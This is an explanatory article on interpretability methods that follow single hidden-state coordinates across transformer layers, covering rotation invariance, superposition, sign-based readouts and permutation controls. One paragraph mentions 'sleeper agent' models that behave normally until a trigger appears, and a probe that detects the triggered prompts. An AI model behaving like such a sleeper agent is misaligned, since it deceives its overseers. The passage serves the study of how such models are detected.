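# Single hidden-state coordinates as interpretable streams across the layers of a language model

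## What it means to follow one coordinate through a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, then changes that list in a series of layers before making its prediction. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what such numbers represent. One of the simplest methods is to pick a single position in the list, say the 1,305th, record its value after every layer, and compare the values for different kinds of text. If the value is high for computer code and low for everything else through most of the layers, the position looks like a stream, meaning a place where anyone can read directly whether the text is code.

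An arbitrary mixture of all the numbers might separate code just as well, in which case the 1,305th would not be special. To see how that could happen, we need to know how the model produces the list.

### Tokens, layers and a running sum

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a starting vector for each token, called the embedding, which is a list of d numbers. Each number is a coordinate, and its position in the list is its index. After each layer the token has a new vector of the same length, called its hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range for d from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096.

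Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it. With h(l) for the hidden state after layer l,

h(l+1) = h(l) + update.

The update is itself a sum of two terms. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the recursion out in full: the hidden state after any layer equals the embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added so far. Residual stream is the name that Elhage and colleagues gave to this running sum. They point out that whatever a layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it, which is what makes it reasonable to follow one number at all. (Both accounts leave out the normalisation step before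 each layer. Neighbouring weights can absorb most of it, and what remains is a rescaling of the whole vector.)

Here is an invented model with four coordinates and three layers. The columns give the vectors for the last token of two texts.

| | Code text | Recipe text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h(0), the embedding | (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.0) | (0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1) |
| update from layer 1 | (0.1, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2) | (−0.2, −0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
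| h(1) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, −0.3, 0.3, 0.2) |
| update from layer 2 | (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.3, −0.4, 0.3) |
| h(2) | (−0.3, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, −0.6, −0.1, 0.5) |
| update from layer 3 | (0.5, 0.3, −0.7, 0.4) | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| h(3) | (0.2, 1.1, −0.4, 0.7) | (−0.1, −0.9, 0.1, 0.6) |

The second coordinate goes −0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 for the code and 0.1, −0.3, −0.6, −0.9 for the recipe. Each sequence is a trajectory. The two move steadily apart from layer 1 onwards, and if more texts showed the same pattern, the second coordinate would be a candidate stream for code. The fourth coordinate also has smooth trajectories, but it rises similarly in both texts and so barely distinguishes them.

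Coordinates in real models also change smoothly. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples and found that most coordinates' values correlate strongly from one recording point to the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. Values tend to grow with depth and keep their sign. This is roughly what one would expect from a running sum with modest updates, and it holds whether or not a coordinate is related to a category.

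Fernando and Guitchounts call a single coordinate of the residual stream a "unit", and others call it a "dimension" or "channel". It is not a neuron in the strict sense. Neurons sit inside the MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and this gives each neuron a separate role in the computation that a residual stream coordinate lacks.

### Directions and rotations

A direction is a set of d weights, one for each coordinate of the hidden state. The hidden state's value along that direction is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by its weight. A single coordinate is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

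A rotation replaces all the coordinates with new ones, each a mixture of the old, while preserving every length and angle. In the toy model, rotating the second and fourth axes of h(3) by 45 degrees produces two new coordinates. One is the sum of the two old values divided by √2, which gives 1.27 for the code and −0.21 for the recipe. The other is the old fourth value minus the old second, divided by √2, which gives −0.28 for the code and 1.06 for the recipe. Before the rotation, the texts differed by 2.0 in the second coordinate and 0.1 in the fourth. Afterwards, they differ by 1.48 and 1.34 in the two new coordinates. The distance between the texts is unchanged, but the difference that was almost entirely in one coordinate is now split between two.

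It matters whether someone has found a direction for a category or a single coordinate for it, because directions are easy to find. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) covers 11 models and reports that texts from different fields of research, such as physics and computer science, form clusters that a flat boundary can separate. A direction and a threshold define such a boundary, and the direction need not line up with any single coordinate.

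Most interpretability tools therefore learn their directions. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which weighted combination of coordinates predicts a label. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set, usually several times larger than d. Researchers want more directions than coordinates because of superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. If the hypothesis is right, each coordinate takes part in many unrelated features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that coordinates or neurons with mixed meanings can arise in other ways.

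### Making the plot

Following raw coordinates requires no learning step. To compare code, recipes and news, for example, a researcher runs a few hundred texts through the model and must choose which token to look at, since every token has its own hidden state. Fernando and Guitchounts took the last token, which in this kind of model is the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole text. But if all the code samples end in a closing bracket and all the recipes in a full stop, a coordinate that tracks brackets will also appear to track code. The other common choice is to average over all tokens. In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) did this for 40 sentences, half conventional ("the dog is outside") and half idiomatic ("bite the bullet"). An average depends less on the final token, but it weakens any signal that appears at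 only a few positions.

The next step is to record the value h(l)[i] for every layer l and every index i. Fernando and Guitchounts read the residual stream twice in each of 32 layers, once before attention and once before the MLP, which gives 64 readings of 4,096 coordinates, or 262,144 numbers per text.

The plot for a chosen index has layers on the horizontal axis, the coordinate's value on the vertical axis, and one line per text, coloured by category. The researcher looks for an index whose colours stay apart. Because 4,096 plots are too many to inspect carefully by eye, researchers usually score every index first and plot only those that best separate the categories. A convenient score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the category has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-member. With 20 code texts and 20 others there are 400 pairs, and if the code text has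 the higher value in 360 of them, the AUC is 0.9. A coordinate unrelated to the category has an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC of 0.1 separates the categories as well as 0.9 does, but the code texts usually have the lower values.

### Why anyone would want this to work

Following single coordinates is attractive mostly because it takes little computation. A probe needs a new fit for each property, and a sparse autoencoder needs millions of recorded hidden states and many hours on specialised chips. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla), the first version of an Amazon study that reads categories from the signs of coordinates, reports that running a model's entire vocabulary through the model takes about 20 minutes on a single chip. The plotting procedure has no training stage, though it still needs labelled texts because the labels determine the colours.

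A raw coordinate has no fitted weights, so reading it also avoids the structure that a learned tool can add. Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. The revised Amazon study, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), cites work in which sparse autoencoders found clean-looking features in untrained transformers. A raw coordinate also has the same index at every layer, whereas a standard sparse autoencoder learns its directions for one layer at a time, and matching them across layers is a separate problem.

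### Five claims in one sentence

"This coordinate is a stream for code" sounds like one statement. It can make at least five, and the evidence for each is different.

1. The coordinate separates the categories at one layer: at some l, the AUC of h(l)[i] is well away from 0.5.
2. It does so at many layers with the same sign, so that code is on the high side throughout, or on the low side throughout.
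3. It does so on new texts, which played no part in choosing the index.
4. It does so better than rotated axes would.
5. The model uses it: later layers compute something from this coordinate that affects the output for code.

A plot provides direct evidence about claims 1 and 2, but the step from claim 1 to claim 2 is larger than the smooth trajectories suggest. If a coordinate correlates at 0.9 with itself from each layer to the next, and each layer's disturbance is independent of the last, the correlation over ten layers is only about 0.35. This may explain why Nalagatla found that the coordinates marking a category at one layer overlap with those marking it at another no more than expected by chance, despite the strong continuity between neighbouring layers.

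Bollepally and colleagues apply the usual procedure in a supplement to their study of idioms. They rank single coordinates by Cohen's d, the difference between the two category means divided by the typical spread within a category, averaged over all layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 coordinates, coordinate 1305 ranks first with a d of 1.94. If the values follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91, so claim 1 looks well supported for the 40 sentences tested. Claim 2 is plausible, though an average can hide layers where the difference disappears. Claim 3 is open because the study used the same 40 sentences to choose the coordinate from 2,048 candidates and to score it. The paper's test with shuffled labels covers a classifier that combines 15 coordinates at each layer, not the ranking.

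Success on fresh sentences would not settle claim 4 either, because some categories differ so much that almost any direction separates them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A single direction, computed from a few question-and-answer pairs unrelated to the trigger, detected the triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two groups of hidden states lie so far apart that many directions separate them. In such a model, many single coordinates would presumably satisfy claims 1 to 3 for the same reason.

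The test for claim 4 is a rotation control, which applies a random rotation to the recorded hidden states, repeats the whole search, and compares the best original coordinate with the best rotated one. There is a theoretical reason to expect the two to perform similarly. Elhage and colleagues observed that a model would behave exactly as before if the residual stream were rotated and every matrix that interacts with it were adjusted to match. They therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes no set of axes more meaningful than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes how trained models differ from this, most visibly in outlier coordinates, whose values are far larger than the rest. These outliers do not show whether the original coordinates are better than rotated ones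 at identifying categories such as code.

Testing claim 5 requires an intervention, because a hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a plot doesn't show whether the information is used. The direct test is to overwrite the coordinate while the model is running, for instance with its value from a recipe, and check whether the predictions become less like code. If they do, that is evidence that the model uses the coordinate. A lack of change is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold the same information elsewhere and use that instead.

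One of claims 4 and 5 can also hold without the other. A later layer may take its input from a broad direction in which coordinate 1305 is one of hundreds with a small weight. Overwriting the coordinate would then shift the output a little, so claim 5 would hold in a weak sense, even though overwriting the value along a randomly rotated axis would shift the output just as much.

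## Theory: why a category rarely shows in one coordinate

Rotating a transformer's hidden states, and its weights to match, leaves its predictions unchanged. But if one coordinate tracked code in the original, usually no single coordinate will track it in the rotated copy. Nothing in the architecture therefore makes training more likely to produce the version with a code coordinate. If the axes are arbitrary, a short calculation shows that any one coordinate should carry only a small part of a category's signal.

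### Rotating a whole model

Let Q be a d × d rotation matrix. Its transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so QᵀQh = h for every hidden state h. The embedding table and the output matrices of attention and the MLP write to the residual stream. The matrices at the start of attention and the MLP read from it, as does the final matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. To rotate the model, we replace every matrix V that writes to the stream with QV and every matrix W that reads from it with WQᵀ. Leaving normalisation aside for now, the computation goes as follows.

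1. The embedding is Qh(0) instead of h(0).
2. A reader computes WQᵀQh = Wh, the same numbers as in the original model.
3. Attention and the MLP therefore receive their usual inputs and produce their usual internal result z.
4. The writer adds QVz, so the new hidden state is Qh + QVz = Q(h + Vz), which is the original hidden state after a rotation.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat at every layer, and the final reader removes the rotation, so the scores don't change. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this as a theorem and calls the property computational invariance. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million independent angles, and none of them affects the predictions.

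van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives the same symmetry and points out that the running sum forces one shared Q on all layers, because a layer can only add its update to a hidden state that uses the same axes. This matters for anyone plotting trajectories. In the rotated model, too, each index refers to the same axis at every layer, and each coordinate changes only by the updates that the layers add. Every rotated copy therefore has its own trajectories, and smoothness from layer to layer is no evidence that the original axes are special. The freedom doesn't extend to the neurons inside the MLP, because of the nonlinear function there.

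### What normalisation changes

A layer normalises a copy of the hidden state before reading it, commonly with RMSNorm or LayerNorm. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. LayerNorm, which is older, does the same but first subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned offset at the end.

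In the earlier toy model, h(3) for the code text was (0.2, 1.1, −0.4, 0.7), and rotating the second and fourth axes by 45 degrees gives (0.2, 1.27, −0.4, −0.28). The squares add up to 1.90 both times, so RMSNorm divides by the same number. But the mean falls from 0.40 to 0.20, so LayerNorm subtracts a different amount. *KroQuant* (2026) reports a similar numerical test of six kinds of normalisation, using random vectors of 64 coordinates and a random rotation. Only RMSNorm gave the same result, up to rounding error, whether the rotation came before or after it.

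Gains also depend on the axes, because each gain scales one coordinate. But multiplying a coordinate by its gain and then by a weight is the same as multiplying it once by their product, so we can fold the gains into the weights that read the normalized state and then rotate the model. Ashkboos and colleagues treat LayerNorm similarly. They fold its mean subtraction into the preceding weights that write to the hidden state, which leaves an RMSNorm model with identical outputs.

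Even without that conversion, LayerNorm breaks very little of the symmetry. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the vector (1, 1, ..., 1), and van Nierop shows that every rotation that leaves this vector fixed is still allowed. The vector weights all coordinates equally, so it favours none of them. This direction also seems to matter little in trained models. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that hidden states have, on average, no component along it, even in models that use RMSNorm, which doesn't remove it.

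### Compression methods that rotate real models

Engineers routinely use this symmetry to make models smaller, because some axes are more convenient than others for quantization, which stores each number with only a few bits. Outlier coordinates make quantization difficult, since a scale coarse enough to include their values rounds the small ones badly. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) therefore rotates Llama 2 models with a randomised Hadamard matrix, which makes every new coordinate an equally weighted sum of all the old ones, with random plus and minus signs. The rotation leaves the output unchanged and removes the outliers at the input to the MLP in the tenth layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. After rounding to 4 bits, the rotated 70-billion-parameter model keeps 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks.

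SliceGPT uses data to choose a rotation for each block (an attention part or an MLP). It aligns the axes with the principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and deletes the axes with the least variation. Because the rotation differs between blocks, the residual stream needs an extra matrix to convert between them. SliceGPT removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its task performance. The smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. The more recent compression methods *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) and *ConQuR* (2026) rely on the same invariance to rotation.

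Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the matrices of a trained model with 200 million parameters and a normalisation layer with no per-coordinate gains. The loss rose very slightly on average, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. A trained transformer can therefore work without its original axes. Its original coordinates might still be easier for a person to interpret, since rotation preserves the information in the hidden states however it was spread across those coordinates.

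### How much of a category one coordinate gets

Suppose the average hidden state for code differs from the average for other text by a vector Δ of length 6 that points in a random direction. Suppose also that, within each group, each of the d = 4,096 coordinates varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1. If the direction is random, every coordinate has the same expected square, so each square averages 1/d (Anderson and Berg, 2017, *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*). A typical coordinate is therefore about 1/√d in size, here 1/64, and the two groups differ by 6/64 = 0.094 standard deviations in such a coordinate.

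To convert a separation s into an AUC, imagine drawing one text from each group and subtracting their values. The difference has a mean of s and a standard deviation of √2, because both texts contribute noise. The code text has the higher value with probability

AUC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a bell-curve variable falls less than x standard deviations above its mean. For s = 0.094 this is 0.53, barely better than guessing. Some coordinates get more than their share of Δ. Among 4,096 random shares the largest is about 3.8 times the typical one, which gives a separation of 0.36 and an AUC of 0.60. That is the luckiest coordinate's true score, measured on unlimited text; in a small sample the best observed score would be higher by chance.

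The direction of Δ separates the groups by 6 standard deviations. Its AUC is 0.99999, so it misorders about one pair in 90,000. The squared separations of independent coordinates add, so the best weighted sum of k typical coordinates separates the groups by 6√(k/d) standard deviations.

| Coordinates combined | Separation | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
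| 1,024 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 6.0 | 0.99999 |

A single coordinate could still separate the groups well if they were much further apart. Δ would need a length of about 30 for the best of the 4,096 coordinates to reach an AUC of 0.9, and about 116 for a typical one. Coordinate 1305 of Llama-3.2-1B separated idiomatic from conventional sentences by 1.94 standard deviations. By the same calculation, if it were the best of 2,048 coordinates only by chance, the two kinds of sentence would have to lie about 24 standard deviations apart in the full space. That seems like a lot, so the coordinate might be special. But chance could still explain part of its score, and the calculation assumes equal, independent noise, which real models don't have.

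### Unequal noise

In general, a coordinate's separation is its share of Δ divided by its own standard deviation, so for the same share of Δ, coordinates that vary less separate the category better. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (Wang, 2026) reports standard deviations from 1.05 to 11.3 across the 2,496 coordinates of a small recurrent model's single hidden state. This model isn't a transformer, but a similar spread would have a large effect in the example above, where dividing a typical coordinate's standard deviation by ten would raise its AUC from 0.53 to 0.75.

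Noise shared between coordinates can also hide a category. For example, two coordinates might share noise with a standard deviation of 10 and each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If code is on average 2 higher in one coordinate and 2 lower in the other, either coordinate alone has an AUC of 0.56. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared noise and raises the AUC to 0.98. A learned direction can combine coordinates in this way, unlike a plot of a single coordinate.

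Shared variation can have the opposite effect when the category itself causes much of it. In a 2026 analysis of models with between 2,880 and 8,192 coordinates, Guda removed one direction, tied to the token that the model predicts, and then estimated the effective dimension of the remaining differences between prompts. This is roughly the number of equally strong directions that would produce the same concentration of variance. For 224 short questions, the effective dimension in instruction-tuned models was about 4. For a more varied set of 96 story openings, it averaged 13.6. Model width made no clear difference.

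In an extreme case, texts would differ in exactly four independent and equally strong ways. One is whether they are code, and the other three follow bell curves. If each coordinate is a random mixture of the four, the median coordinate separates code from other text with an AUC of about 0.73. About one coordinate in 15 happens to consist mostly of the code component and has an AUC above 0.99. A model with 4,096 coordinates would therefore have about 270 near-perfect "code coordinates". None of them is privileged, because any random rotation would produce about as many.

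So the dilution calculation applies to a category that makes a modest difference among many others. It can badly underestimate how well a single coordinate separates categories when the texts come from a few sharply different groups, as they usually do in plots. The choice of texts probably matters a great deal. By the same measure, Wang found an effective dimension of 398 across ordinary running text, though in a different kind of model. Someone who compares only code, recipes and news should expect to find coordinates that separate them, whether or not individual coordinates are meaningful.

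### Too many features for any set of axes

If a model represented at most d features, along directions at right angles to each other, some rotation would give each feature its own coordinate. The symmetry argument implies only that training doesn't favor that rotation. Under superposition, no such rotation exists, because there are more features than coordinates and most features have to share. Nalagatla and colleagues describe the usual view that one must first find "the right rotation of the basis" to read a concept. Under superposition, a rotation could at best do this for some of the concepts.

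McCormick's *Reading and Writing with Projections* gives an example in which three speaker settings (bass 0.8, volume 0.5 and treble 0.4) have to fit into two coordinates. McCormick stores each setting along its own direction, with the three directions about 120 degrees apart, and adds the results to get the vector (0.33, 0.15). Neither coordinate equals any of the settings. Reading along the three directions doesn't recover them either, and instead returns 0.35, −0.10 and −0.25, because each reading includes parts of the other two settings.

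Real models avoid most of this interference because they have thousands of coordinates. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, and McCormick's one random trial gave −0.017. If only a few features are active at a time, projecting the hidden state onto a feature's direction gives nearly the right value for that feature. A single coordinate doesn't benefit in the same way, because it adds together small contributions from every active feature, and the code feature's contribution can't be separated from the others using that coordinate alone.

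If every feature has a random direction, each coordinate of a hidden state is a sum of many small random contributions, so the d values for one token should follow a bell curve. Elhage and colleagues tested this with kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur and is 3 for a bell curve. After a random rotation, their model's hidden states had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

### What signs preserve

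Some methods, including that of Nalagatla and colleagues, keep only the signs of the coordinates. Two results from geometry explain most of why the signs alone are useful, and they assume nothing about the coordinates, not even that each one is meaningful.

Take two vectors at an angle θ and pick a random axis. Do the vectors have the same sign along it? Only the part of the axis that lies in the plane of the two vectors matters, so let it turn through a full circle in that plane. Its product with the first vector changes sign twice, each time the axis is perpendicular to that vector. Its product with the second vector does the same, but θ later. The signs therefore disagree over two arcs of size θ out of a full circle of 2π, and

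share of axes with opposite signs = θ/π.

In *Sign-Full Random Projections*, Li (2018) traces this result to Goemans and Williamson (1995) and to Charikar, who used it in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* to estimate the similarity of two objects from compact summaries. Unrelated vectors are about 90 degrees apart and agree in sign on 50% of axes, while vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart and agree on 67%. With 2,560 axes, the standard error of the percentage that agree is about 1 percentage point, so the gap is about 17 standard errors. Even a cosine of 0.1 produces a gap of about 3 standard errors.

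The formula holds for random axes, and at least roughly for a model's own coordinates if the hidden states have no special alignment with them. Suppose instead that two vectors have a cosine of 0.5 only because they share one huge coordinate. Their signs would agree in about 50% of the original coordinates, but in about 67% after a random rotation. Outlier coordinates can thus make the original axes worse for this purpose than random ones.

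Hidden states may also have a large average shared by all texts, which raises the baseline for sign agreement. In Wang's model, states more than a thousand tokens apart still had a cosine of about 0.65, almost all of it due to this average. By the formula, such states agree in sign on about 73% of random axes, whatever the texts are about. Even unrelated texts would therefore look similar against a baseline of 50%. Subtracting the average first, or using unrelated texts as the baseline, corrects for this.

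The other result concerns how much of a vector survives when we replace each coordinate with +1 or −1. The cosine between a vector v and its signs is

(|v₁| + ... + |v_d|) / (√d × length of v),

which equals the average absolute value of the coordinates divided by their root mean square. For bell-curve values this ratio is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Anderson and Berg derive it as an angle of 37 degrees, which is small compared with the 90 degrees between unrelated vectors. The ratio is high because the vector is spread out. If all of v were in one coordinate out of 4,096, its cosine with any pattern of signs would be only 1/64. So when a model still works after someone discards the magnitudes, as Nalagatla and colleagues found at the final layer, that fits a representation spread over many coordinates at least as well as one with a few meaningful ones.

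Anderson and Berg also found a case where the approximation fails. In the first layer of an image-recognition network they trained with binary weights, the signs preserved much less than in the other layers. The input to that layer was small patches of pixels, which vary mostly in overall colour and brightness and so aren't randomly oriented relative to the axes. They suggested rotating the data, taking the signs and rotating back.

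Code, the category that was 6 standard deviations away, can also be detected by counting signs. For each of the 4,096 coordinates, we record whether code tends to be on the high or low side, and for each text, we count the coordinates that fall on the side expected for code. If zero lies midway between the groups, a code text falls on the expected side in about 51.5% of coordinates, so no single coordinate is informative. But code texts average about 2,109 matches and other texts about 1,987, with a standard deviation of 32, so the groups are 3.8 standard deviations apart and the AUC is 0.997. Replacing the weights with their signs multiplies the separation by 0.80, and replacing the data with their signs multiplies it by 0.80 again, which reduces the original 6 to 3.8.

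In this example, the category is easy to detect from all the coordinates together, even though it barely shows in any single one. Nalagatla and colleagues use a similar count but include only coordinates that separate a concept fairly well by themselves. We can't tell from a high score on such a count whether the model's own axes are special, because the same count would work after a random rotation.

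### What would break the symmetry

The symmetry fails whenever an operation acts on the residual stream's coordinates one at a time and the neighbouring matrices can't absorb it. A few architectures include such an operation. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a model that normalises a layer's output just before adding it to the residual stream. The gains then act after the last matrix and after the division by the vector's length, so rotating the weights changes the function. Coarse rounding also breaks the symmetry. *DFRot* (2024) notes that randomised Hadamard matrices work better for quantization than arbitrary random rotations, even though neither affects the model before rounding.

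Training can break the symmetry even when the architecture doesn't. If two training runs of a model without per-coordinate gains start from weights that differ only by a rotation, plain gradient descent keeps the two models rotated copies of each other, because each update is proportional to the gradient, which rotates with the weights. If the random starting weights are equally likely in every orientation, the final axes are arbitrary too. This argument fails for models with per-coordinate gains because, although we can absorb the gains after training, they are separate weights tied to particular axes during training.

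Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, is also tied to the axes. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARO* that several newer optimisers amount to running a version of Adam in rotated coordinates, and they got faster training by choosing the rotation deliberately. The axes therefore affect how a model learns. They also affect the finished model, since Elhage and colleagues found a kurtosis far above 3 in the hidden states they had not rotated.

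## Statistical controls: telling a stream from chance

A search for streams can turn up a coordinate by luck, even if the axes of a trained model aren't arbitrary. The best of several thousand scores looks good even when no coordinate is related to the category.

### How high the best coordinate scores by luck

Nalagatla and colleagues use a score for which this is easy to calculate. They take 50 tokens from a category such as animals, run each token through the model on its own, and record the sign of every coordinate. If p⁺ is the share of animal tokens for which a coordinate is positive, and p⁻ is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary, the coordinate's score is

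0.5 + |p⁺ − p⁻|/2.

A coordinate that is positive for every animal and negative for everything else scores 1.

A coordinate that is unrelated to animals and positive for half of all tokens can still score 0.65 by chance. Its p⁻ is almost exactly 0.5, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Its signs on the 50 animal tokens behave like 50 coin tosses, which gives p⁺ a standard error of √(0.25/50) = 0.071 and the score a standard error of half that, 0.035. To score at least 0.65, the coordinate must have the same sign on at least 40 of the 50 animal tokens. The probability of this is about 1 in 42,000 for a single coordinate, but in a model with 2,560 coordinates, the probability that at least one reaches that score is about 6%.

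If one unrelated coordinate stays below some score with probability F, then D independent ones all stay below it with probability F^D. With D = 2,560, setting F^D to 0.5 gives a median best score of 0.63, which is 3.64 standard errors above 0.5. Setting it to 0.95 gives 0.65, or 4.27 standard errors above 0.5, a score that the best coordinate would exceed by chance in one search out of twenty. Doubling the number of coordinates raises these scores by less than 0.01. The number of tokens matters much more. With only ten animal tokens, about five of the 2,560 coordinates would have all ten on one side by chance and score 0.75, the level at which Nalagatla and colleagues count a category as discoverable.

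They also measured the effect of luck directly by drawing 100 random sets of 50 tokens, finding the best-scoring coordinate for each set, and taking the 95th percentile of those scores.

| Model | Coordinates | 95th percentile, calculated for independent coordinates | 95th percentile, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.651 | 0.631 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.651 | 0.646 |
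| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.654 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.656 | 0.648 |

The measured values are slightly lower, as expected, because coordinates that vary together provide fewer independent chances of a lucky match, and a coordinate that is positive for 80% of the vocabulary has a standard error of only 0.028. The best coordinates for the study's real categories average 0.85 to 0.88, so luck in picking the best coordinate can't explain these averages.

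Plots usually compare few texts, which makes it more likely that an unrelated coordinate will separate them by chance. With m texts in the category and n outside it, the AUC of an unrelated coordinate has a standard error of √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). If we count an AUC of 0.1 as equivalent to 0.9, the best of 4,096 independent such coordinates typically reaches about 0.83 with 20 texts in each group, 0.71 with 50 and 0.61 with 200.

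The same kind of calculation applies to coordinate 1305 of Llama-3.2-1B, which ranked first of 2,048 for distinguishing 20 idiomatic sentences from 20 conventional ones, with a separation of 1.94 standard deviations. If all 2,048 coordinates were unrelated to idioms, the largest separation would typically be about 1.25 and would reach about 1.5 one time in twenty. So the two sets of sentences probably differ in this coordinate. The true separation is probably smaller than 1.94, though, because ranking favours coordinates whose separation was increased by chance in this sample.

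### Why agreement across layers is not replication

Separating code from other text at 30 layers in a row is weaker evidence for a coordinate than passing 30 independent tests, because the layers all process the same texts and each one only adds to the previous value. If the code texts happen to have higher values at layer 10, they start layer 11 with the same difference.

Suppose a coordinate is unrelated to code and its values correlate at 0.9 from each layer to the next. The chance difference between the code and non-code groups then also correlates at 0.9 from layer to layer. This difference has the same sign in ten consecutive layers more than a quarter of the time, compared with once in 512 cases if the layers were independent. An average over 32 such layers is only about as precise as an average over 2.4 independent ones.

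Lines that stay apart across a whole plot are therefore common among unrelated coordinates, and they are even more common among the few that someone picked for plotting. Searching for the best layer as well as the best coordinate makes matters worse, by an amount that depends on how strongly the layers correlate. Both problems have the same solution, which is to leave each text's trajectory intact and shuffle the labels between texts. (Shuffling the order of the layers tests the shape of the trajectories, not their relation to a category.)

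### Shuffled labels and random token sets

Shuffling doesn't require independent coordinates or balanced signs. The researcher keeps the recorded hidden states, reassigns the labels "code" and "other" at random, and repeats the search. After B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula because it controls the false positive rate for any number of shuffles B. A small B only raises the lowest possible p, which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

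A permutation test has to repeat the search for the best coordinate each time the labels are shuffled. If a researcher picks the coordinate using the real labels and then tests only that coordinate on the shuffled labels, the test compares the best of 4,096 coordinates with a typical one. With 50 texts in each group, an AUC of 0.71 would then have a p-value of about 0.0003, even though about half of all searches would find a coordinate that good by chance.

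*Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, *Dead Salmons* replaces the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random numbers and tests whether the principal components of each layer correlate with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Without a correction, some of the components show a significant correlation at the 5% level.

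Shuffling rules out chance but few other explanations. Fifty animal names have a good deal in common besides naming animals. They are nouns, for example, and few of them are very rare. Fifty random tokens usually have no such properties in common, so a coordinate that tracks any of them will score higher on the animal names than on the random sets.

The unit of shuffling matters too. If the same word occurs in many texts, their hidden states resemble one another, and shuffling text by text makes the null distribution too narrow. A possible remedy is based on the control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). These give each word a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found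 that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

A weakness of control tasks is that the hidden states may already hold the information a random task requires, since they record which word they belong to. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that queries a language model through a prompt reached 74% accuracy on randomly assigned parts of speech, although another test had suggested that the probe learned little by itself. A single coordinate with a fixed threshold can hardly memorise words, so selectivity matters less for it. But it is still worth assigning the shuffled labels by word, or by document when several texts come from the same document.

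### New texts and a second dataset

The simplest protection against a lucky choice is to choose the coordinate and its sign on one set of texts and score it on another. The number of candidates then doesn't matter, because only one coordinate is scored on the new texts. With 50 new texts in each group, an AUC of 0.60 is better than chance at the 5% level, whereas the best of 4,096 coordinates on the original texts would reach 0.71 by luck. The new score is also an unbiased estimate of how well the coordinate separates texts of this kind. A shuffle test on the original texts can show that the best coordinate separates the groups better than chance, but it doesn't correct the inflated score.

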